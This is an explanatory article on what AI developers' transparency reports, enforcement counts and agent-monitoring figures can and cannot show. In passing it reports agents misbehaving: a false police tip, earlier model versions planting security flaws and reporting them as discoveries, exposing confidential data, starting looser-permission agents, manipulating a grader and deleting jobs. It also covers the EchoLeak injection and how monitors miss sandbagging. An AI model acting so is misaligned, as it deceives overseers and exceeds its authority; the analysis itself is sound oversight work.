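# Periodic transparency reports on AI systems: what they can and cannot show about behaviour and alignment

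## How an AI system's logs become a published report

In a transparency report, a company publishes, usually at fixed intervals, figures about matters that outsiders cannot observe. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now issue such reports about their own systems or file them with governments. They take many of the figures from their logs, the stored records of what users and an AI system wrote and did, including the system's use of tools such as a web browser. A typical figure is the number of accounts a developer closed for breaking its rules.

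Internet companies were the first to publish transparency reports, initially about government demands. In April 2010 Google began publishing how often governments demanded users' data or the removal of content. Google's *A new look for our Transparency Report* describes this tool as the first of its kind. *Case Study #3*, by the think tank New America, traces the decision partly to China and partly to Google's wish to reform the American law on police access to data. Few companies followed until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, exposed the extent of government surveillance. Within a year the number of reports grew by 367%, according to *History of Transparency Reports* by TSPA, a professional association for people who moderate online platforms. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first company to report on the enforcement of its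 own rules.

Etsy's step changed what the numbers measured. A company can count every government demand it receives, because each one arrives as a letter or an order. But it has to find breaches of its own rules before it can count them, so the total depends on how hard it looks. Companies also counted in different ways and left their terms vague, and New America complained that this made their figures hard to compare or combine. Reports on AI systems now have both problems.

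Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stayed close to the older pattern in its first periodic report, published in February 2025. The report covered five measures: banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and government requests for data (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic updates its enforcement figures every half-year, most recently with 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) gives these figures and also lists reports on malicious actors and a report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discloses incidents case by case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the batch of 16 September 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the California Legislature's *Transparency in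 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to report their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. These summaries are due every three months by default and stay confidential.

Some documents with similar names contain no counts from logs. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is labelled "Q2 2025" but consists of answers to a questionnaire about how the company classifies and manages risks. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, mainly gives results from tests done before release.

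### What the log contains

One small incident illustrates the path from log to report. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident 83 days later, on 9 October, as the Associated Press recounts in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

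Haiku 4.5 was working as an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. A transcript is the full log of one agent run or one conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what a complete transcript would contain. It starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request, followed by any outside material the model took in, such as the text of a webpage, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an action), and its answers and actions. The software around the model also keeps its own records, such as those of filters and calls to other programs, and timestamps and session identifiers link all these records.

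For the Philadelphia run, such a transcript would include the text of the police page, any reasoning that came before the form, and what the model typed into it. Only the site's operators could see what happened to the tip, so the transcript would leave that out. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues note that snapshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. They also caution that a reasoning trace does not always match the reasoning behind the model's final action.

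Developers also keep logs for only a limited time. According to Ezell and colleagues, in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Later investigations therefore depend on early detection. If a customer complains 40 days after a run that no one had flagged, the transcript may already have been deleted.

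### From a flag to a disclosure

Staff cannot read millions of transcripts, so developers use a monitor, an automated system (often an AI model) that reads them and flags suspicious ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a technical documentation page for customers, describes one that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions when the consequences matter, such as before transferring sensitive data or deleting something. The monitor runs asynchronously (the agent does not wait for it), so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

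OpenAI's customers connect their software to its models through one of two interfaces, the Responses API or the Chat Completions API. For the models in question, the monitor covers only requests through the Responses API. Other safety checks apply to Chat Completions requests. A misbehaving agent can therefore appear in these statistics only if the customer chose the Responses API, a choice that may have nothing to do with safety.

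OpenAI states that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that it does not establish that the agent acted against instructions or that the user broke a rule. The monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work. A person then has to review the flagged case and decide whether something went wrong and, if so, what kind of problem it was. The Philadelphia tip is hard to classify. One reviewer could call it a misalignment incident, an event in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Another could blame the task, because a model told to perform example tasks on random live webpages is likely to submit forms. The classification determines which row of a table the event appears in, or whether it appears in a table at all.

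The developer then decides whether to publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including who reports to whom, whether anyone enforces the reporting, and whether an event counts if it could have caused harm but didn't. A developer that reports voluntarily decides most of these itself. OpenAI has set itself deadlines of six or twelve business days for simpler cases, though security and legal obligations can delay the details.

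The public sees only a small part of the material under review, though how small is hard to say. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outside researchers, were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. OpenAI had published six cases ten days earlier. The gap between these numbers gives some idea of how much sorting happens before publication, but their ratio would be misleading because many of the episodes may turn out to be harmless or duplicates.

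### The arithmetic of a published count

Each step lets through only a share of the real cases, and four terms describe what gets lost or added. *Coverage* is the share of all activity that a developer logs and a monitor reads. *Recall* is the share of real cases of a behaviour, among the transcripts it reads, that the monitor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. The *denominator* is the total activity against which a count must be set to give a rate. For cases that come in through the monitor, the number that finally appears in a report is then

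published count = events × coverage × recall × share confirmed × share disclosed

In an invented example, a developer's systems produce 10 million transcripts in half a year, and 100 of them contain a certain kind of misbehaviour.

| Step (invented figures) | Share that passes | Real cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Events that occurred | – | 100 |
| Logged and read by the monitor (coverage) | 0.9 | 90 |
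| Flagged (recall) | 0.5 | 45 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 0.8 | 36 |
| Disclosed | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The report would list about four cases. If the developer then installs a better monitor and recall doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, the published count also doubles, to 7.2, although the systems behave exactly as they did before. A newspaper could truthfully write that reported incidents had doubled. If better training also halves the number of events in the same period, the count stays at 3.6 and doesn't show the improvement.

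A reader who does not know the shares cannot infer the number of events from the published count. Under the formula, four published cases correspond to four events if every share equals 1, but to nearly 2,800 if recall is 0.1, the disclosure share is 0.02 and the other figures are as in the table. Small counts also vary by chance. If each of the 100 events had the same independent 3.6% probability of reaching the report, seven or more would appear in about 7% of half-years even if nothing had changed.

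The formula leaves out precision because reviewers should reject false alarms, but low precision still adds to their workload. In the example, only one transcript in 100,000 contains misbehaviour, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the roughly 9 million harmless transcripts it checks, it produces about 900 false alarms alongside the 45 real cases, a precision of just under 5%. Reviewers must then read about 945 transcripts to confirm 36 cases. A developer with too few reviewers may make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers recall and therefore the published count.

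A count of incidents is meaningful only relative to the number of transcripts it came from. Four cases in 10,000 transcripts is a rate a thousand times higher than four in 10 million, and if usage doubles while behaviour stays the same, the number of cases doubles too. The choice of unit also matters. A two-line exchange and an agent's work over several hours may each count as one transcript, though the agent has had far more opportunities to do something wrong.

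In practice, some events are easier to find than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 events in the example are obvious, such as an agent deleting a user's files, and 50 are hidden, such as an agent making up a figure and concealing that it did so. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Average recall is still 0.5 and the report still lists about four cases, but nine in ten of the flagged cases are obvious ones, so a reader would conclude that the systems rarely conceal anything. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between the cases reported and all the cases that occurred, caused by how someone finds or chooses them. Coverage can also produce one, if misbehaviour clusters in traffic that no monitor reads.

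Search methods add their own selection effects. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which AI models search real conversations for conscious or unconscious signs that a user was poorly served, then work out what the model did wrong. This can find failures that nobody thought to test for. It is likely to be worst at finding behaviour that doesn't affect how the user responds, such as a convincing falsehood that the user accepts. Cases that employees notice or outsiders report don't come through the monitor, and they are skewed towards whatever people happen to notice.

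### Three questions that readers bring to a report

Readers of these reports may want to know what the system did, what the developer did about it, or whether the system is aligned, meaning that its goals and dispositions match what its developer and users intend, including in situations not yet seen. A good answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the evidence on whether models follow their model spec (the developer's published description of how they are meant to behave) into behavioural evidence, which comes from observing the models, and process evidence, which comes from understanding how the developer works. An incident report offers some of each. Most enforcement records, which cover the warnings, bans, appeals and referrals that follow violations of a developer's rules, are process evidence,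 and they concern users' conduct at least as much as the model's. A rise in bans could come from more abuse or from stricter enforcement, and neither would show that the model's behaviour had changed.

In the Philadelphia case, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip, and Anthropic said it was modifying the model's training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Whether the model is aligned depends on why it filled out the form and what it would do elsewhere, which a published summary rarely establishes. Ezell and colleagues show the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described what happened, but not whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from genuine requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.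 The second possibility would be much more worrying for alignment, and investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to determine which occurred.

Chan proposes that developers publish results at set intervals after release on how closely their models follow each behaviour in the spec. These results could show whether an incident was isolated or part of a pattern. He acknowledges that an adherence score of 95% may be hard to interpret, and that developers might write vaguer specs to score well. A developer is also unlikely to publish a spec that mentions an objectionable behaviour such as a secret loyalty, so a model could follow its published spec closely and still have such a loyalty.

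## Counts of banned accounts, appeals and abuse reports

Anthropic has published ban figures for four half-years, starting with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). In July 2026 it added figures for the first half of that year, when it banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. The last three columns below are ratios of the published totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 100 bans |
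|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

These rates are approximate because Anthropic rounds its totals, one user may appeal several times, and an appeal from January may concern a ban from December. Still, they clearly show that in 2026 users appealed about as often as before, but an appeal was three times as likely to succeed.

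### Why the number of bans jumped

The simplest explanation is that Claude had more users, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts exist or how many people sign up. Revenue is a rough substitute. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Bans rose 16.5-fold over the same twelve months, only slightly more than revenue. However, revenue can grow without new accounts if existing customers spend more. Net revenue retention in the filing was about 900%, meaning that a given group of customers was spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

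Bans also have not always risen as Anthropic has grown. They fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025, while Anthropic was quickly gaining large customers. CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported in September 2025 that the number of accounts on course to bring in more than $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months.

A second possibility is that Anthropic began banning people for more kinds of violation. In August 2025 it named only its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it had added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts the countries where people may use Claude. The total can therefore include people who asked harmless questions from an unsupported country. But Anthropic first used this wording with the figure for late 2025,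 which was only 1.45 million. CNA also reported the stricter rule for Chinese-controlled companies before the jump. The change of rules can't explain the rise on its own, though stricter enforcement of the same rules might.

There is little evidence of such enforcement in the months in question. In May 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, in *Claude почав масово блокувати акаунти росіян* (2026), relayed reports that several hundred users in Russia had lost their accounts, a tiny number next to 11.4 million. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian account of the share-sale documents, puts the revenue from users who resold access or used Claude in unsupported countries at $1.66–2.33 billion for January to September 2026, or 5–7% of the total. The main tightening seems to have come when Anthropic stepped up its checks in August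 and September, after the latest ban figures end. The revenue also suggests that much rule-breaking continued alongside the bans, since Anthropic explained that it keeps receiving payments until it identifies and blocks an offender.

Mass-created accounts could also inflate the count, because one operator can open thousands and each adds to the total when Anthropic closes it. The copying campaigns that Anthropic has described are far too small to explain the jump, though. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reported that Anthropic linked more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers that were extracting Claude's capabilities to train their own models. Those accounts would make up about 0.2% of the 11.4 million banned.

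The steady appeal rate is better evidence against a sudden flood of throwaway accounts. If genuine users had lost 1.45 million accounts, as in the previous half-year, and the other 10 million had belonged to bots whose operators never appealed, Anthropic would have received about 52,000 appeals, or 0.5 per 100 bans. It actually received 398,000. Bots could still explain the rise if they already made up most of the bans in 2025, or if their operators also appeal.

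More misuse and better detection are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because Anthropic doesn't publish the recall of its detection systems. A more sensitive system would probably also catch more innocent users, which fits the higher success rate of appeals. But appeals would also succeed more often if Anthropic had hired better reviewers or become more lenient. Anthropic gives separate figures for only one kind of abuse, child safety. Child-safety reports roughly tripled while bans rose nearly eightfold, and even if every such report in early 2026 had led to a ban, those bans would make up only 0.13% of the total.

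The published figures are thus evidence against two simple explanations, the new rule wording and a wave of bots whose bans nobody appealed. They aren't enough to distinguish between the others. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), noted that Anthropic had published no breakdown of the reasons for its bans, and relayed a complaint from someone who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending a message. A table of bans by reason and account age would answer much of the question. If, for example, 9 million of the banned accounts had lasted less than an hour, the jump would mostly concern sign-ups, and we would learn little from it about how people use Claude.

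### How many bans were mistakes

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.37% of the accounts it banned. This is a floor on the errors it has admitted, provided that it reversed those bans because they were wrong and not, say, to give users a second chance. The number of actual errors depends on how many wrongly banned users appealed and how often the reviewers agreed with them:

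wrongful bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The following combinations are all consistent with 42,000 overturned bans. The percentages in the first two columns are invented, except 3.5%, the overall appeal rate.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
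| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 11% |

The last row gives the same answer as applying the 10.6% success rate to every ban. That calculation assumes that wrongly banned people appeal no more often than everyone else. But a programmer who has lost months of work has a much stronger reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account, and this selection effect makes the estimate of 1.2 million too high.

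The number of wrongful bans could also be higher than 1.2 million, because reviewers may reject appeals that deserve to succeed and some users may be unable to appeal at all. IT之家 relays complaints about an appeal page without a form and about support requests that an automated system closed. If only 3.5% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers granted half of those appeals, there would be 2.4 million wrongful bans.

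Appeals would rarely succeed if most of the people who appealed had broken the rules, so the low success rate doesn't establish IT之家's view that appeals are close to useless. To narrow the possible explanations, reviewers would need to re-examine a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones.

### Child-safety reports

American AI companies report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic counted 421 pieces of content for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half. For early 2026 it lists 15,079 reports rather than pieces of content. One report can cover several pieces, so the 2026 figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

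The detection method changed as well. Until mid-2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it also mentioned classifiers, AI systems that can recognise images missing from the databases of known ones. In early 2026 hash matching produced 12,614 reports and the new classifier 2,018, while 193 concerned other matters such as grooming or trafficking. Hash matching alone produced two and a half times as many reports as there were pieces of content in the whole previous half-year, so the classifier cannot be the main reason for the latest rise.

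These three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the stated total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The gap suggests that the total includes something the categories leave out, because counting some reports in two categories would make the sum higher than the total. OpenAI explains in its report for early 2025 that its totals include supplemental reports and that the same user or image can lead to several reports. Anthropic may count in a similar way.

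OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is 8.4 times Anthropic's number of reports. Without the number of users or uploaded images at each company, readers can't tell whether the ratio reflects a larger service, more abuse per user or more thorough detection.

Even within OpenAI's own series, the growth rate depends on the unit counted. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) records that the company filed 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces a year later. Reports grew 79-fold, while pieces of content grew 23-fold.

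### Figures from other developers

OpenAI's page also lists government requests for user data. In early 2026 there were 620 requests for data without conversation content, 146 for data with it and 28 emergency requests. The page gives no total for banned accounts or appeals, so it has no figures to compare directly with Anthropic's ban counts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. One question is whether a developer publishes statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy. The researchers modelled this part of the index on social media companies' reporting. In the same revision, they replaced older questions about how developers justify enforcement decisions and handle appeals. Anthropic met all but two of the criteria that OpenAI met, and neither exception concerns enforcement.

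Developers scored 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Wan and colleagues found that usage, meaning how much people use a model and with what effects, was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. This finding matters more for enforcement figures than the average score does, because readers need usage figures to judge whether a number of bans is large or small. The website of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current.

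### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online companies to publish regular figures on content moderation in a standard format. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the features of the Claude.ai website that fall under the law. Some of the actions it counts have little to do with conversations, such as when Anthropic's outside search provider blocked web addresses at the company's direction. Anthropic says the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. Because this report and the half-yearly ban series cover different services, regions and months, an outsider can't use one to check the other.

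OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes several counting rules that a reader of the spreadsheet alone could miss. OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. If it removes an item and closes the associated account, it counts two actions. It calculates the median handling time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume, so a subcategory with five notices counts as much as one with 5,000. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable across services or periods.

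Social media companies have more experience with these reports, and the law provides a way to check them. A platform must send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database and publish totals in its own reports. The totals should match the records. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million database records and compared them with the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, the first period under the standard format. The figures below are for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

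| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | about 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | about 29 |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |
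| X | none | 20.87 million | – |

The mismatches run in both directions. For actions taken after a user's notice, Snapchat had about 1.76 million records in the database and 2,961 in its report. Some of these gaps may come from different definitions rather than unrecorded decisions, but a reader who sees only one source wouldn't know a gap exists.

The user counts used as denominators can be wrong too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even when Trujillo and colleagues added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 1.65 times the total.

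The platforms also had to state how well their automated moderation works. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content but a recall of 0.15%, meaning that it caught about one violation in 700. Facebook reported a recall of 52%. A system can have high accuracy and low recall when violations are rare, because it can flag almost nothing and still be right about almost everything. A developer that publishes only the accuracy of its monitor could therefore be hiding that the monitor misses most violations.

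Standard templates have not fixed older problems with the data. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, found that a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the new reports. A common format and a legal duty are therefore not enough to make a company's totals reliable, and Anthropic's worldwide ban count has neither, though these findings don't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures are wrong.

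### Threat intelligence reports

Developers also publish accounts of individual cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyber attacks, fraud, biological misuse and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

One case involves a group whose methods match Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group used Claude to build and manage its hacking tools, and its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote and retested the code until it went undetected. A count of bans would show none of these details, and the operators' accounts would add only a few to a total in the millions.

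Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They can therefore show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how common it is. This selection may also distort trends within the report. Anthropic writes that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes, but such operations are also the most novel, so they may dominate the report even if most criminals use Claude only to draft emails.

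Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which it says have strong safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but it could also be that fewer attackers used those models, or that those who did were better at avoiding detection.

The number of accounts in a case is a poor guide to its seriousness. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) reports that the largest copying campaign, which Anthropic attributes to people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts. The earlier campaigns by three Chinese developers used about seven times as many accounts for roughly a tenth as many exchanges.

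OpenAI publishes similar case studies. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for invented personas and to produce code that automated their logins. Here too, investigators found the cases and then selected them.

### Why the figures concern users more than models

If a user asks Claude to write malware, Anthropic may ban the account whether Claude refuses or complies, so the number of bans does not show whether the model behaved well or badly. A ban for using Claude in an unsupported country may involve no objectionable request.

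Child-safety reports have the same limitation. Hash matching accounted for 84% of Anthropic's reports in early 2026. It checks the images users upload, so the result does not depend on Claude's answer. OpenAI says it detects such uploads, stops the model from complying, then bans the account and reports the user. Reports could therefore rise even if the model refused every time.

Threat reports contain more evidence about the model. In the espionage case, Claude did much of the work the operators asked for, so neither its training nor the safeguards around it prevented that use in time. Case studies don't include the number of similar requests Claude refused, which a reader would need to judge how often this happens.

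Even a complete record of such failures would mostly show whether a model helps people who mean harm. When an agent ignores its instructions or deletes files it should have left alone, its user has broken no rule and may be the victim, so the developer has no reason to close the account. Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, would not add to the counts of bans, appeals or child-safety reports.

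## Rates of flagged behaviour among AI agents

Monitors that read agents' transcripts can catch misbehaviour even when no user has broken a rule. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from such monitors. The figures cover agents that the companies' own staff use, largely for programming, so they are only weak evidence of how the same models behave for customers.

### OpenAI's coding agents

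In March 2026 OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring covered tens of millions of transcripts, and about 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. OpenAI defined the severity levels itself, and its safety and security staff reviewed the moderate cases.

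"Tens of millions" is too imprecise to give an exact alert rate. 1,000 alerts would be a rate of 0.01% with 10 million transcripts and 0.002% with 50 million. Many of the alerts came from tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the alert rate in ordinary work must be lower.

OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The gap is small but not random, because an employee who builds an unusual setup may also give the agent unusual freedoms.

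OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and found further incidents that might have gone unnoticed. The comparison with employee reports tests recall only on cases that a person noticed, which are likely to be the obvious ones.

Suppose 200 real cases occur and employees report 20 of them, all obvious. The monitor flags those 20 and 5% of the other 180, or 29 in total. Both of OpenAI's statements would be true of this monitor, but its recall would be 14.5%.

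Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete searches. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to the example, this method gives 29 × 20 ÷ 20 = 29 cases, which would mean that the monitor missed nothing. The method fails here because it requires the two searches to be independent, and both the employees and the monitor tend to find the obvious cases.

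Estimates of a monitor's recall are also less certain when they are based on few reported cases. If a monitor flags all 10 reported cases, its recall on cases of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it flags all 100 of 100 reported cases, the lower limit is 97%.

By March, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, as the monitor. A model might be lenient with copies of itself, and an OpenAI researcher has said that this is partly why several monitors, some of them older models, read each transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a little evidence for this concern. The model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

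### Anthropic's rates for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers. In the system card, Anthropic lists what its monitors found while its own staff used the model. Most of the rates are shares of completions, which are single pieces of output from the model. An agent's run usually contains many completions.

| Behaviour | Published rate or count |
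|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a user's task | below 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | below 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | below 0.0002% |
| Trying to manipulate an AI system that was judging its work | fewer than 10 cases |
| Sandbagging, overtly malicious actions, long-term deception or evasion of oversight | none found |

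Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. In the dishonest cases, earlier versions of the model inserted security flaws into software they were meant to inspect, then reported the flaws as discoveries. In the data transfers, the model put confidential material on webpages that outsiders could open, to show it to the user's colleagues. Anthropic found no clear dishonesty in the final version, but did find transfers of this kind.

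Anthropic sorted the cases by type and called them "rare" or "very rare", but its list has no severity scale like OpenAI's. The card also mentions a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. So there can be a number of incidents that took up staff time and led Anthropic to change the model's training, even when the percentages are this small.

Anthropic held the model back from its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff tested its alignment, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of many of the worst behaviours and the difficulty of imitating very long agent sessions in automated tests. Figures from real use are therefore worth having, even if they are imperfect.

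### How much Anthropic's monitors miss

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, describes two monitors. One reads what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts the agent received. Both are versions of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Together they cover most agent use inside the company, but only small samples of some other traffic.

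The monitor that reads prompts flags about 1% of the internal traffic it checks. A second automated stage discards 95% of those flags and summarises the most concerning cases, and a researcher receives about 30 summaries a week. Since each published rate is below 0.01%, nearly all the original flags must have been harmless or removed at a later stage.

In Anthropic's tests, this monitor flagged all the dangerous transcripts that the company had generated artificially. It also flagged five of seven transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour from real internal use. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall on these runs from about 29% to 96%. Recall was about 0% against the best attack strategy devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

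The second stage can also miss cases. Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and this stage passed on four. In real use, the first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage passed on neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company also changes the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall.

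These tests are much more informative than OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, because they don't rely on users noticing the misbehaviour. But the planted cases cover only kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, and the monitor's recall on other kinds may be far lower.

### What a count of zero means

Both companies found no cases of the most serious behaviour. Finding no cases sets an upper limit on how often the behaviour happens, and that limit depends on how many transcripts the monitor checked and how well it detects the behaviour.

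Suppose that each of n transcripts independently contains a certain behaviour with probability p, and that the monitor flags a real case with probability r, its recall. The probability that it flags no real case at all is then

(1 − p × r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × r)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a zero would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when n × p × r equals 3:

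upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ (n × r)

With perfect recall, the bound is 3/n. If none of 10 million transcripts is flagged, the bound allows the following numbers of real events.

| Recall | Highest rate consistent with zero | Expected events in 10 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

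OpenAI's count of zero scheming cases rules out frequent scheming of any kind that its monitor can recognise. But if the monitor catches only one case in a hundred, hundreds of scheming transcripts could have gone unflagged.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in a serious incident, so a recall of 1% is a plausible assumption. Recall per incident can be higher than recall per action, because one flag may be enough to alert staff. If an incident consists of 100 actions and the monitor flags each with an independent probability of 1%, it will flag at least one of them 63% of the time. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misinterprets the situation at the start will probably continue to do so. A second stage that discards 95% of flags may also discard a lone flag.

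The bound is harder to calculate for Mythos Preview because Anthropic reports rates but not the number of completions. Anthropic describes at least two cases of clear dishonesty and gives a rate below 0.0002%, which implies a rough minimum of a million completions. Zero cases in a million completions would allow a rate of up to 0.0003%, assuming perfect recall. Only some of those completions came from the final version of the model, so the bound for that version alone would be looser.

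The zero rate is least informative about sandbagging. Anthropic's best guess is that recall on individual transcripts is high for most kinds of misalignment risk from coding agents, except strategic sandbagging. An agent that deliberately does mediocre work leaves a transcript much like that of an agent that tried and failed, so a monitor could read all of it and find nothing to flag.

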